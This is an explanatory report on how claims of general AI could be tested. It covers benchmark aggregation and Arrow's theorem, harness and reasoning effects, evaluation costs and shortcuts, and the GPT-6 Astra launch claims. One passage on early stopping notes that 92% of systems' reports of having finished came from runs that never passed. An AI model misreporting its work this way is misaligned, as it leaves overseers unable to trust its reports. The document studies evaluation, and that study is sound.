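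A finite suite can still be informative, just as a poll of a thousand people can represent a country of millions. Benchmarks also agree with one another considerably. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Lanctot and colleagues consider this overlap wasteful because correlated tasks partly repeat each other, but it also means that a suite can omit some tasks without losing much information.

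A combined score can also predict results of a different kind. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with models' *time horizons*, which measure how long people need to do the tasks a model can complete. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. Epoch has since made time horizons one of the 59 benchmarks in its index, so they are no longer an independent check on it.

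This defence works for ranking language models on tasks that a computer can set and grade. But part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, as it did in Krakauer's data. More importantly, a poll represents a country only if people in every region have a chance of being chosen, and driving on roads and treating patients had no chance of being chosen for these suites.

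## Combining results from different tasks into one verdict

Even a suite that included driving and medicine would leave testers with several separate results. A computer can combine them in an instant, but the choice of formula can decide the verdict. Suppose that testers have scored two systems from 0 to 100 in all four families:

| System | Images | Driving | Medicine | Forecasting | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
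|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 | **70** | 52 | 10 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | **65** | **65** |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so A gets (90 × 10 × 90 × 90)^(1/4) ≈ 52. A is the more general system by the first rule, and B by the other two.

### How far a strength can offset a weakness

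The arithmetic mean measures generality as a total, so a point gained in medicine makes up for a point lost in driving, however bad the driving already is. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so a system whose score halves in one task family has to double its score in another to keep the same result. Low scores therefore pull the result down more than they do in the arithmetic mean, although A could still overtake B by raising its driving score from 10 to 25. The minimum measures generality as the absence of weak spots. It depends only on the lowest score, so A would still get 10 if its other three scores fell to 10.

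*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* describes these rules as members of one family. The formula raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results and then reverses the power:

mean = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* goes to −∞. The paper's measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. For the ten ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, the paper reports an arithmetic mean of 58% (one point above their total), a geometric mean of 16% and a combined score of 24%.

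The two lower figures are less reliable than they look. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would by itself make the geometric mean zero, so the paper replaces that score with a millionth of full marks. Replacing it with a hundredth would give a geometric mean of about 39%, and nothing in GPT-5's results favours one replacement over the other.

Averages also need a common scale. A score of 65 in driving has to be as good as a 65 in forecasting, although one starts from crash rates and the other from Brier scores. If the testers had scored driving from 0 to 200, B would win even on the arithmetic mean, by 81 to 73. B would still win on the geometric mean by the same ratio as before, because doubling every driving score multiplies both geometric means by the same factor. But the comparison of geometric means does depend on where the testers put zero.

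### Tasks as voters

Testers can avoid the choice of scale by using only the order of the systems on each task. Social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, deals with the same problem in elections, where voters correspond to tasks and candidates to systems. The simplest rule, majority comparison, ranks one system above another if the first does better on more tasks. This rule can fail to produce a consistent ranking even with only three systems and three tasks.

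| Place | Images | Driving | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Third | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on images and medicine, Y beats Z on images and driving, and Z beats X on driving and medicine. Whichever system the testers put first, another one beats it on two of the three tasks.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such circles in real results, with performance measures rather than tasks as the voters. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and the brevity of its answers, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. A deliberate search found circles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

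In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority comparison. With at least three systems and two tasks, no method of turning the separate rankings into an overall one can meet all of these conditions:

1. The method works for any combination of rankings.
2. It always produces a consistent order, without circles.
3. If one system beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
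4. The order of two systems depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on any third system.
5. No single task always decides the result.

Majority comparison breaks the second condition. HELM's original leaderboard used the *mean win rate*, the share of head-to-head comparisons a system wins across all tasks. This rule never produces a circle, but it breaks the fourth condition. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) shows this with nine tasks. Four tasks rank the systems X, Y, Z; three rank them Y, Z, X; and two rank them Z, X, Y. X and Y win ten comparisons each, so they tie.

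Then a fourth system joins. It does worse than Y on all nine tasks, but better than X on three of them. Y now has 19 wins and X only 16, so Y moves ahead although no task ranks X and Y differently than before. (The paper prints 17 for X, which leaves the order the same.)

Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use rankings. An arithmetic mean of scores meets the fourth condition, because adding a system doesn't change the other systems' means, but it again requires scores from different tasks to be on a common scale.

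### Diverse tasks make rankings unstable

Zhang and Hardt wanted to know how serious these problems are in practice. They first measured a benchmark's *diversity*, the extent to which its tasks rank systems differently:

diversity = 1 − 12*S* / (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*))

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *m* the number of systems. Each system's total is the sum of its places over all tasks, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If three tasks all rank three systems in the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so *S* is 18 and the diversity is 0. In the circle above, every system has a total of 6, so *S* is 0 and the diversity is 1.

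They then measured *sensitivity*, the most that the overall ranking can move after a change that should not matter. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between systems on a task but keeps their order. In the example at the start of this section, A leads B by a total of 75 points in three families and trails by 55 in driving. Randomising half the answers in those three families would cut A's lead there to 37.5 points and put B ahead overall, although A would still come first in all three.

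For benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt checked how much adding weaker systems to the comparison could change the order of the top fifth of the systems.

They tested seven benchmarks of the first kind, including GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU and the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. The eleven of the second kind were three versions of HELM, seven parts of a related suite for image generators, and one programming benchmark. The table gives three results from the first kind. OpenLLM is Hugging Face's leaderboard of open language models.

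| Benchmark | Tasks | Diversity | Pairs of systems that can swap order | Largest move by one system, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 9 | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 6 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the first group, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that could swap and at 0.77 with the largest move. The correlations were weaker for the win-rate benchmarks, at 0.61 and 0.50. In more than half of these benchmarks, adding weaker systems could move one of the leaders by at least half the length of the ranking.

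These are worst cases, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging change and allowed it to randomise 99% of a task's answers. When at least half of the answers on every task had to stay intact, 13% of OpenLLM's pairs could still swap. High diversity can also arise by chance. OpenLLM accepts almost any model, and if many of them are about equally good, random variation will order them differently on each task.

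Randomising a task's answers has the same effect as giving that task less weight in the average. Zhang and Hardt's finding for the first group therefore means that the ranking depends heavily on the weights when tasks disagree. This is a problem for a test of general intelligence, which needs weakly correlated tasks to cover many abilities. The more a family of tasks such as driving broadens the test, the more the overall ranking depends on the weight testers give that family.

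To assess a claim of general intelligence, testers can compare one candidate with the human baseline instead of ranking many systems. With only two alternatives, Arrow's theorem does not apply and majority comparison cannot produce a cycle. If the candidate beats people in three task families but fails badly in the fourth, the verdict still depends on how much weight the fourth gets.

### When a consistent ranking exists

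Arrow's first condition requires a method to cope with every possible combination of rankings, but the troublesome combinations may be rare in practice. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues looked for three patterns that allow majority comparison to meet all of Arrow's other conditions. (The first two guarantee this only for an odd number of voters.)

- **Single-peaked:** the systems fit on a line, for example from small to large, so that every measure's ranking has one peak on the line and falls away on both sides.
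- **Group-separable:** every set of three or more systems contains a group that all the measures rank entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Nearly unanimous:** any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of systems.

The circle of X, Y and Z fits none of these patterns. In a single-peaked pattern with three systems, for instance, one system never comes last, but in the circle each system comes last once.

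They checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures on HELM's results for MMLU. The single-peaked pattern held in all 57 subjects for 40.9% of the combinations, the group-separable pattern for 34.7% and the nearly unanimous pattern for 13.2%. A consistent order can exist without any of these patterns. Majority comparison produced a consistent order in 94% of the individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

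The 94% figure is probably too high for a broad test. Most of the sets contained only three to five models, and the patterns became rarer in larger sets. The result also depended on how similar the measures were. With three measures of accuracy, the order was consistent every time, but with one measure each of accuracy, speed and length, it was consistent in 81% of cases. The tasks in a broad test, such as driving and medicine, may have even less in common than accuracy and speed do, which could make a consistent order less likely.

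Even when the full ranking fails, a partial answer is often available. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public platform for machine learning, only four fitted one of the patterns, but 40 gave a consistent order. On another 21, the full order was inconsistent but one model beat every other. For 18 of the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues could name a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

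### Choosing a voting rule

Since no voting rule is perfect, testers can choose one whose faults matter least for their purpose. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, offer eight rules and illustrate them with four systems and five tasks:

| Place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | P | P | Q | R | S |
| Second | Q | R | S | Q | Q |
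| Third | R | S | R | S | R |
| Fourth | S | Q | P | P | P |

Three of the rules pick three different winners:

- *Plurality* counts first places, so P wins with two, despite coming last on the other three tasks.
- *Borda* gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, and Q wins with nine points.
- *Threshold* looks for the fewest last places, and R wins because it has none.

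Plurality suits someone who wants the best specialist, while Threshold is closer to the idea behind the minimum. A fourth rule, *Copeland*, compares each pair of systems by majority. A system's score is the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it. Copeland also picks Q.

The choice of rule affects whether programs appear to have passed human level. On the SuperGLUE leaderboard that Rofin and colleagues used, the human baseline came fourth by average score. It came first under Copeland, because no program beat it on more tasks than it beat that program. On GLUE, the human baseline rose from 15th by average score to second under Plurality. Reports that programs had passed the human baseline on these suites were therefore true of the average score, but on SuperGLUE they were not true of the majority of tasks.

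Under all of these rules, adding a third system can change the order of two others, but this happens less often under some than others. Rofin and colleagues started with two systems from GLUE, added the others one at a time and counted how often the order of the first two changed. It changed about eight times on average under Borda and fewer than three times under Copeland. When no two systems tie on a task, Borda gives the same ranking as HELM's mean win rate.

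Win rates do have the advantage of being the hardest to rig. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training to bring it to the top of a leaderboard, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. On the hard part of BIG-bench, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model needed 22 tasks under the mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean and 12 under majority comparison. But the mean win rate is also one of the rules that adding a new system disturbs most.

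### Publishing a profile instead of a score

Testers can also publish the results as a profile instead of combining them, like the list of GPT-5's ten ability scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* concludes that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, including the one it proposes. A profile needs no common scale, so driving results can stay in crashes per million miles. It can also be published in stages, so the image results can appear years before the last medical trial ends.

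A profile can still hide weaknesses, because each score in it may be an average. GPT-5's 40% for visual processing combines scores of 50% for perception, 67% for generating images, and 0% for both visual reasoning and spatial scanning.

Profiles also make systems harder to compare, because one system is clearly more general than another only if it does at least as well on every entry. If two systems were equally likely to win each entry, and the entries were independent, the chance that one of them would win every entry would be 1 in 8 with four entries and 1 in 512 with ten.

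Someone who needs a yes or no, such as a regulator or the judge of a bet, still has to add a rule for combining the results. The simplest is to require human level on every task. The scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues has the same effect, because a system scores 100% only if it gets full marks in all ten abilities. Such a system would also score 100% under a geometric mean or a minimum instead of an arithmetic mean, so the choice between them affects only systems that fall short. Testers can set the rule before seeing any results, which adds no time and prevents anyone from choosing a rule to suit a particular candidate.

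Requiring a system to pass every test makes it more likely that a human-level system will be wrongly rejected. Suppose each of ten tests has a 5% chance of failing a human-level system, and these errors are independent. The system would pass all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Allowing one failure would raise that to 91%, but it would also let through a system like A, which is excellent in three families of tasks but can hardly drive.

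## Testing a system of many parts: settings, cost and shortcuts

Results from different kinds of task can be combined into one verdict only if they come from the same system. A developer could test a model with several harnesses and publish the best score for each kind of task, which might mean one harness for medical questions and another for programming. The combined results would then describe several systems, and nobody would know whether any one of them could do all the tasks.

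A score measures a complete system made up of the model, the harness, the tools and the *reasoning setting*, which controls how much intermediate text the model writes before it answers or acts. The system can change without the tester's knowledge. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies replaced the model behind a product name without notice, and that resellers could deliver compressed versions of a model under its usual name.

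### 243 systems from five parts

Developers can build 3⁵ = 243 different systems if they have three options for each of five parts, such as a model, a harness, a search tool, a memory and a reasoning setting.

A plan that needs fewer tests is to start with one system and change a single part at a time. Each of the five parts has two other options, so this takes 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 tests. The plan works if the effect of each part doesn't depend on the others. If it does, the parts *interact*, and the plan can fail.

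*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, to test systems that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The table shows the score and average time per task for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, run either through a direct connection or in Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming.

| Reasoning setting | Direct connection | Codex |
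|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.8% in 74 seconds | 75.6% in 145 seconds |
| Medium | 75.6% in 119 seconds | 67.6% in 189 seconds |
| High | 81.6% in 161 seconds | 79.6% in 325 seconds |

Luna scores 61.8% with the direct connection at the low setting. Switching to Codex adds 13.8 points, and so does raising the setting to medium. A tester who had tried each change alone would expect both together to give 61.8 + 13.8 + 13.8 = 89.4%. The actual score was 67.6%, almost 22 points lower. With 50 tasks, differences of a few points could be chance. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times at one setting, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Luna's scores may vary more because it fails more tasks, but a 22-point shortfall is unlikely to be chance.

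If no more than two parts interact at a time, testers can estimate the effect of every pair by building a well-chosen set of 81 systems instead of all 243.

A claim of general intelligence concerns one system, so an outside tester does not need to test the others. But developers choose among them by score, and publishing the winner's score exaggerates its ability. Suppose each of the 243 systems has a 70% chance of solving any task in a 100-task benchmark. Their scores will vary by luck, and the best will typically be about 82%. Developers can avoid this error by choosing the system on one set of tasks and scoring it on another.

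### Changing the harness or the reasoning setting

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to compare models and harnesses under the same conditions. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, scientific work, web browsing and customer service. They made 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task.

On the web browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, Anthropic's Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so the choice of harness could favour one company. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points. Because both the model and the harness differ, we can't tell how much each contributes to the ninefold difference in cost.

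Harnesses written for one benchmark usually beat a general-purpose harness. With the same models, the specialised harness won 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific results and 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons. The specialised harnesses' better results are a problem for claims of generality, because a specialised harness contains its authors' knowledge of the task. A candidate that needs a new harness for each task family gets part of its breadth from the people who write the harnesses. Testing it in one harness throughout would remove that help but probably lower its scores.

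More reasoning does not reliably improve results. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. The best setting also depends on the task. In *cua-speedrun*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at both the low and the medium setting, but the medium setting took twice as long. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, moving from low to medium raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%. A tester who chose the low setting based on OSWorld would have badly underestimated the model on longer tasks.

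Less reasoning does not always save time. An older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 492 seconds per OSWorld task at the low reasoning setting and scored 33.6%. At the medium setting, it took 268 seconds and scored 57.6%. The model wrote less text at the low setting but kept repeating actions that had failed, so it needed 56 steps on average, compared with 32.5 at medium.

Speeding up one part can slow down the whole system. Aggarwal and colleagues' software initially spent 12.7 seconds per task carrying out GPT-6 Astra's actions and returning screenshots. They cut this to 0.3 seconds, but the average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Screenshots now arrived before programs had finished responding, so they sometimes didn't show the window Astra had just opened, and it had to check again.

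Some failures come from the test software. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks the system had met at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. One customer service harness included questions from the benchmark among its worked examples, which gave away answers. The researchers had already paid for the runs when they discovered this by using a language model to search the records, and they had to discard the results.

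### What one test costs

The 21,730 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the median cost of testing one system on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800, though the paper's cost table lists only seven, whose medians add up to $790. At $790 per test, changing one part at a time would cost about $8,700 for 11 tests. Testing the 81 combinations would cost about $64,000, and testing all 243 would cost about $192,000.

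Newer tests can be far more expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compiles the costs of running three leading mid-2026 models on programming benchmarks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 long projects, such as repairing a program that analyses climate data. The table gives the cost of testing one system once on a whole benchmark.

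| Benchmark | Type of task | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | $13 on average | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Online Mind2Web | Web browsing | Over $450 on average | Kapoor and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | $715 to $935 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Software repair with images | $641 to $2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| CUA-World-Long | Long desktop tasks | About $4,000 for GPT-5.4 | Aggarwal and colleagues |
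| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Long command-line projects | $285 to $30,581 | Li and colleagues |

In the last of these tests, each run could take up to three hours. The models averaged 94.3 minutes of computing and $48.41 per task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score and by far the highest cost, $397 per task. Li and colleagues calculated costs from list prices and ignored discounts for text a model has already processed, so the real bills may be lower.

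Long tasks are expensive because the harness resends the run's whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, the cost of a run grows with the square of the number of steps. If the steps also come at a steady pace, the first, second and third hours of a run would account for 11%, 33% and 56% of its cost. The measured shares were 18%, 31% and 51%. The first hour's share was higher than predicted, probably because some runs ended early.

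Every model used at least 83% of its budget on tasks it never solved. Astra used an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved task. Ending all runs after one hour would have cut the cost by 82%, but it would also have lost the 42% of successes that came later.

A one-hour limit would also have changed the ranking. Tencent's model hy4 would have dropped from fourth place to ninth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from eighth to 13th. Hy4 needed fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol to solve a typical task (58 against 68), but each step took 141 seconds, compared with 23 for the fastest model. Scores under a time limit therefore partly reflect the speed of the computers that run a model. Several of the researchers work at Tencent, whose model benefited from the longer limit, but many other models were also still making progress after an hour.

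Tests on images and video can require a lot of computing even when the tasks are simple questions. *A2Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined ten benchmarks of the visual and spatial understanding that a robot would need. On eight graphics processors, the full set took 2.4 hours for a small model and 412.9 hours, or about 17 days, for the slowest, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that reasons at length before it answers. A version of the same size that answers directly took 56 hours. With ten times as many processors, the slowest model would need about 41 hours, since the questions are independent.

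### Long tasks and human times

Testers can run many tasks side by side, but not the steps of a single long task, because each step depends on the ones before it. Running the 77 three-hour projects one after another could take almost ten days. Running them all at once still takes up to three hours, and would take a week if each project took a week.

Building long tasks is slow too. Li and colleagues describe handmade tasks as expensive, because each needs a realistic project, a correct solution and a reliable grader. They created 30 of their tasks in a more automatic way:

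1. They chose a working scientific or engineering program.
2. They ran it on several different inputs.
3. They gave the candidate six of the inputs with the program's results and kept three others hidden.
4. The candidate had to write a program that behaved the same way, and the hidden cases determined its score.

This method supplies correct answers without a person solving the task, but it does not show how long a person would need or how well people would do. A human baseline would show both, but it would be expensive. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks that each take an expert a month, and testers want three experts per task. They would need 150 months of expert work, or about 24,000 hours. At $100 an hour, the baseline would cost $2.4 million, and it would take a month even with 150 experts working at the same time. Some experts would probably give up or make mistakes, so testers would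 have to recruit more.

### Running fewer tasks

The simplest way to save money is to drop tasks that reveal little about which system is better. Ndzomga proposes this procedure:

1. Collect the results of earlier systems on the whole benchmark.
2. For each task, calculate the share of systems that solved it.
3. Keep the tasks with a share between 30% and 70%.
4. Run new systems on those tasks alone, and publish their ranking.

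The reasoning comes from the statistics of exams. If a system has a chance *p* of solving a task, the result gives information about its ability in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 for a task the system solves half the time, 0.09 at 90%, and about 0.01 at 99%.

Across seven benchmarks, the procedure removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. On the six with cost data, it reduced the typical cost of testing one system from $723 to about $276. The ranking of the systems changed little. Even when the earlier results came from different harnesses than the one used for the new system, the rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order.

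The scores themselves were much harder to predict. With the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, results on the subset explained 90% of the variation in full scores when the earlier results included systems with the same harness. With an unfamiliar harness, that fell to 65%. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the procedure to support claims about a system's absolute ability, which include claims of human-level intelligence.

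Testing people on the same subset would not solve the problem, because the procedure discards tasks that nearly all earlier systems failed. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Earlier systems almost always solved 30 of them, sometimes solved 50 and never solved 20, while people solve 90% of each group. A new candidate solves all 30 easy tasks, 45 of the middle 50 and none of the hard 20, so it scores 75% on the full benchmark, compared with 90% for people. But the procedure keeps only the middle 50, on which the candidate and people both score 90%.

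The procedure also needs results from at least five to ten earlier systems, and about 15 before the choice of tasks becomes stable. It fails when few tasks are of medium difficulty. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, only 4 of 65 tasks qualified. A large jump in ability can make an old selection useless, because the new system solves nearly everything in it, and testers then have to return to the full benchmark. The shortcut is therefore least reliable for the candidates most likely to prompt a claim of AGI.

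Aggarwal and colleagues choose a subset that keeps both hard and easy tasks. They record which systems solved each task, fully or partly, and look for a small group of tasks with the same mix of these results as the whole benchmark. A program starts from a trial selection and swaps tasks when doing so brings the mix closer to the benchmark's, then repeats this from 100 different starting points. To check the method, they leave out one system at a time, choose tasks using the others, and compare the omitted system's result on the subset with its result on the full benchmark. They accept a subset size only if the subset results have a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full results.

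By this standard, 50 of OSWorld's 295 tasks were enough, which cut the testing time by 85%. OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take much longer, needed 52 of its 63 tasks, a reduction of 17%. The method therefore saved the smallest share where each task is most expensive to run. Builders of expensive benchmarks tend to include few tasks, which leaves less to remove.

A2Eval selects questions without using the results of earlier systems. Language models sort the questions by the ability each one requires, a program groups similar questions within each ability, and the test keeps the most typical question from each group. This reduced the number of questions from 24,519 to 3,781 and the slowest model's testing time from 412.9 hours to 89.4. The shorter test's ranking of 13 models had a correlation of 0.94 with the full test's ranking.

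However, the shorter test also gives the abilities different weights. Questions about spatial relations make up 13% of it, compared with 43% of the original. One model's score rose from 48.4% to 61.5%, while another's rose by less than two points, so scores from the two tests are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues argue that the new weights are better because the new ranking agrees slightly more with human judgements of the models' plans (a correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.83). With only 13 models, such a small difference could easily be chance.

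### Stopping a run early

Running fewer tasks does nothing to reduce the cost of each remaining task. Shi and colleagues reduce that cost by ending a run once its outcome looks predictable. In one example, a system repaired a fault in a program at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps on checks that changed nothing. Their method works as follows:

1. They collect complete records of earlier systems on the same benchmark, with the final result of each run.
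2. They train one program to recognise runs that will succeed and another to recognise runs that will fail. Both use signs such as repeated commands, error messages and the time since the last change to a file.
3. While a new system works, both programs estimate their probabilities again after every step.
4. If either probability passes a set threshold, such as 95%, the run ends and the prediction counts as the result.

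Testers can't rely on the system to report when it has finished, because in the tests by Li and colleagues, 92% of such reports came from runs that never passed.

On SWE-bench Verified, early stopping saved 26% of the steps. It ended about 35% of the runs early, and 95% of its predictions for those runs were correct. The systems' scores changed by 1.1 points on average, and their order hardly changed. Lowering the threshold to 75% saved 63% of the steps but changed the scores by 4.1 points on average.

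On Terminal-Bench, the method saved 25% of the steps when the training records contained no runs by the same model, but 18% when they contained none with the same harness, at a similar level of error. Records from other harnesses are less useful because the harness affects the order in which a system reads, edits and tests.

Early stopping can also be unfair to the strongest systems. On two of the three benchmarks, Shi and colleagues ranked systems using only the program that predicts failure, because the one that predicts success was unreliable there. A wrong prediction of failure can only lower a score, and a system that succeeds more often has more successful runs that could be stopped by mistake. On Terminal-Bench, when the training records included no runs by the same model, systems lost 2.0 points on average, and two of the leading systems lost 3.6 and 4.6 points. A candidate that works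 in a new way, for example by planning for a long time before it changes any file, might look like earlier systems that were stuck.

Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for developers who compare many versions of their own system, but full runs for published scores. Developers can combine early stopping with a smaller set of tasks. If the smaller set cuts the cost by 58% and early stopping cuts the rest by 26%, the cost falls to 0.42 × 0.74 ≈ 31% of the original. The real saving may be smaller, because the outcomes of medium-difficulty tasks are probably the hardest to predict.

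### Choosing the next task from earlier results

Testers can use each result to decide what to run next, instead of fixing the tasks in advance. Lanctot and colleagues call this active evaluation. In every round, a program chooses one task and two systems, receives both scores and updates its ranking. It can then use fewer runs on comparisons whose outcome is already clear.

One way to keep the ranking is the Elo system, which chess players use. It gives each system a rating *R*, and predicts that system *i* will beat system *j* with probability

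1 / (1 + 10^((*R_j* − *R_i*)/400))

Two systems with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 400 points gives the stronger system a 91% chance. A run between equals is therefore much more informative than a run between a strong system and a weak one.

Lanctot and colleagues compared several methods on artificial data and on stored results from Atari games. Elo reliably reduced the ranking error, even in a version that picked tasks and systems at random. Much of the benefit can therefore come from how a program combines the results, even if it doesn't choose the next test cleverly. When the ranking of systems varied greatly from task to task, choosing tasks that represented the different rankings reduced the error faster. The researchers measured efficiency by the average error over all rounds, which can't be converted into a fixed percentage of tests saved.

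Active evaluation is a poor fit for slow tasks because each choice has to wait for the previous result. With stored Atari scores, there is no wait. With three-hour projects, 20 rounds would save most of the cost of running all 77 projects at once, but would take up to 60 hours instead of three. In medicine, a round could last two years.

### How long the whole set takes

The total cost is the sum of the costs of the four task families, but testing the families side by side takes only as long as the slowest one. The table gives an example in days. The waiting times come from cases described earlier: 50 days for ForecastBench's main leaderboard, 16 months for Waymo's fleet to drive far enough to test its death rate, and two years of follow-up in the breast screening trial. The other figures are invented.

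| Family | Computing | People's work | Waiting for outcomes | Total | Total with computing ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 4.3 |
| Forecasting | 1 | 4 | 50 | 55 | 54.1 |
| Driving | 5 | 25 | 480 | 510 | 505.5 |
| Medicine | 1 | 60 | 730 | 791 | 790.1 |

The four tests would take 1,363 days, or 3.7 years, if run one after another, and 791 days if run side by side. Making computing ten times faster would shorten the image test by 39% but the side-by-side total by less than a day, because the medical test still determines that total. The shortcuts for choosing tasks and stopping runs have the same limit, since they mainly save computing.

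Doubling the fleet would cut the driving test from 510 days to 270, but the whole set would still take 791 days because medicine takes that long. If testers accepted a medical outcome that appears within 90 days, medicine would take 151 days, and driving would become the slowest family at 510. They would need both changes to bring the whole set down to 270 days.

If developers replace the model after one year, testers can repeat the image and forecasting tests within two months, but a repeat of the medical trial would end 1,156 days after the first one began.

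Parallel testing also works less well in the slow task families when testers want to compare many versions of a system. They can copy software and run 243 versions on the same images at once, but in a trial the size of the breast screening study, each version would need its own group of about 53,000 women, so 243 versions would need almost 13 million.

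## One candidate tested: GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, 3 September 2026. By Sunday, two senior executives had linked it with the arrival of AGI. Results from some quick tests were already available, but no road test or trial with patients that began at release could have finished by then.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When reporters pressed him, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept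 or spiritual concept" (Goldstuck, *AI is now superior to humans*). OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, posting "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that he credited Astra and mentioned its training on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia sells. Semafor had reported in April that Huang had recently said AGI was already here, so he thought earlier systems also met his standard, whatever it is.

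The AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. This makes their claims hard to confirm or refute.

### What had been measured at launch

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains 40 rows of scores in nine groups, including coding, science and cybersecurity. The table shows six of these rows, alongside the scores of OpenAI's previous leading model.

| Test | Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
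|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline part | Long desktop tasks | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| HealthBench Professional | Doctors' questions at work | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks in real software | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks done by typing commands | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows with many steps | 18.1% | 41.4% |

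These tables compare Astra with other models but not with people, so most of the scores don't show whether it has reached human level. OpenAI also gives the best score from any reasoning setting, so each result looks slightly better than a user of one setting should expect. Even so, other models beat Astra in five rows. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

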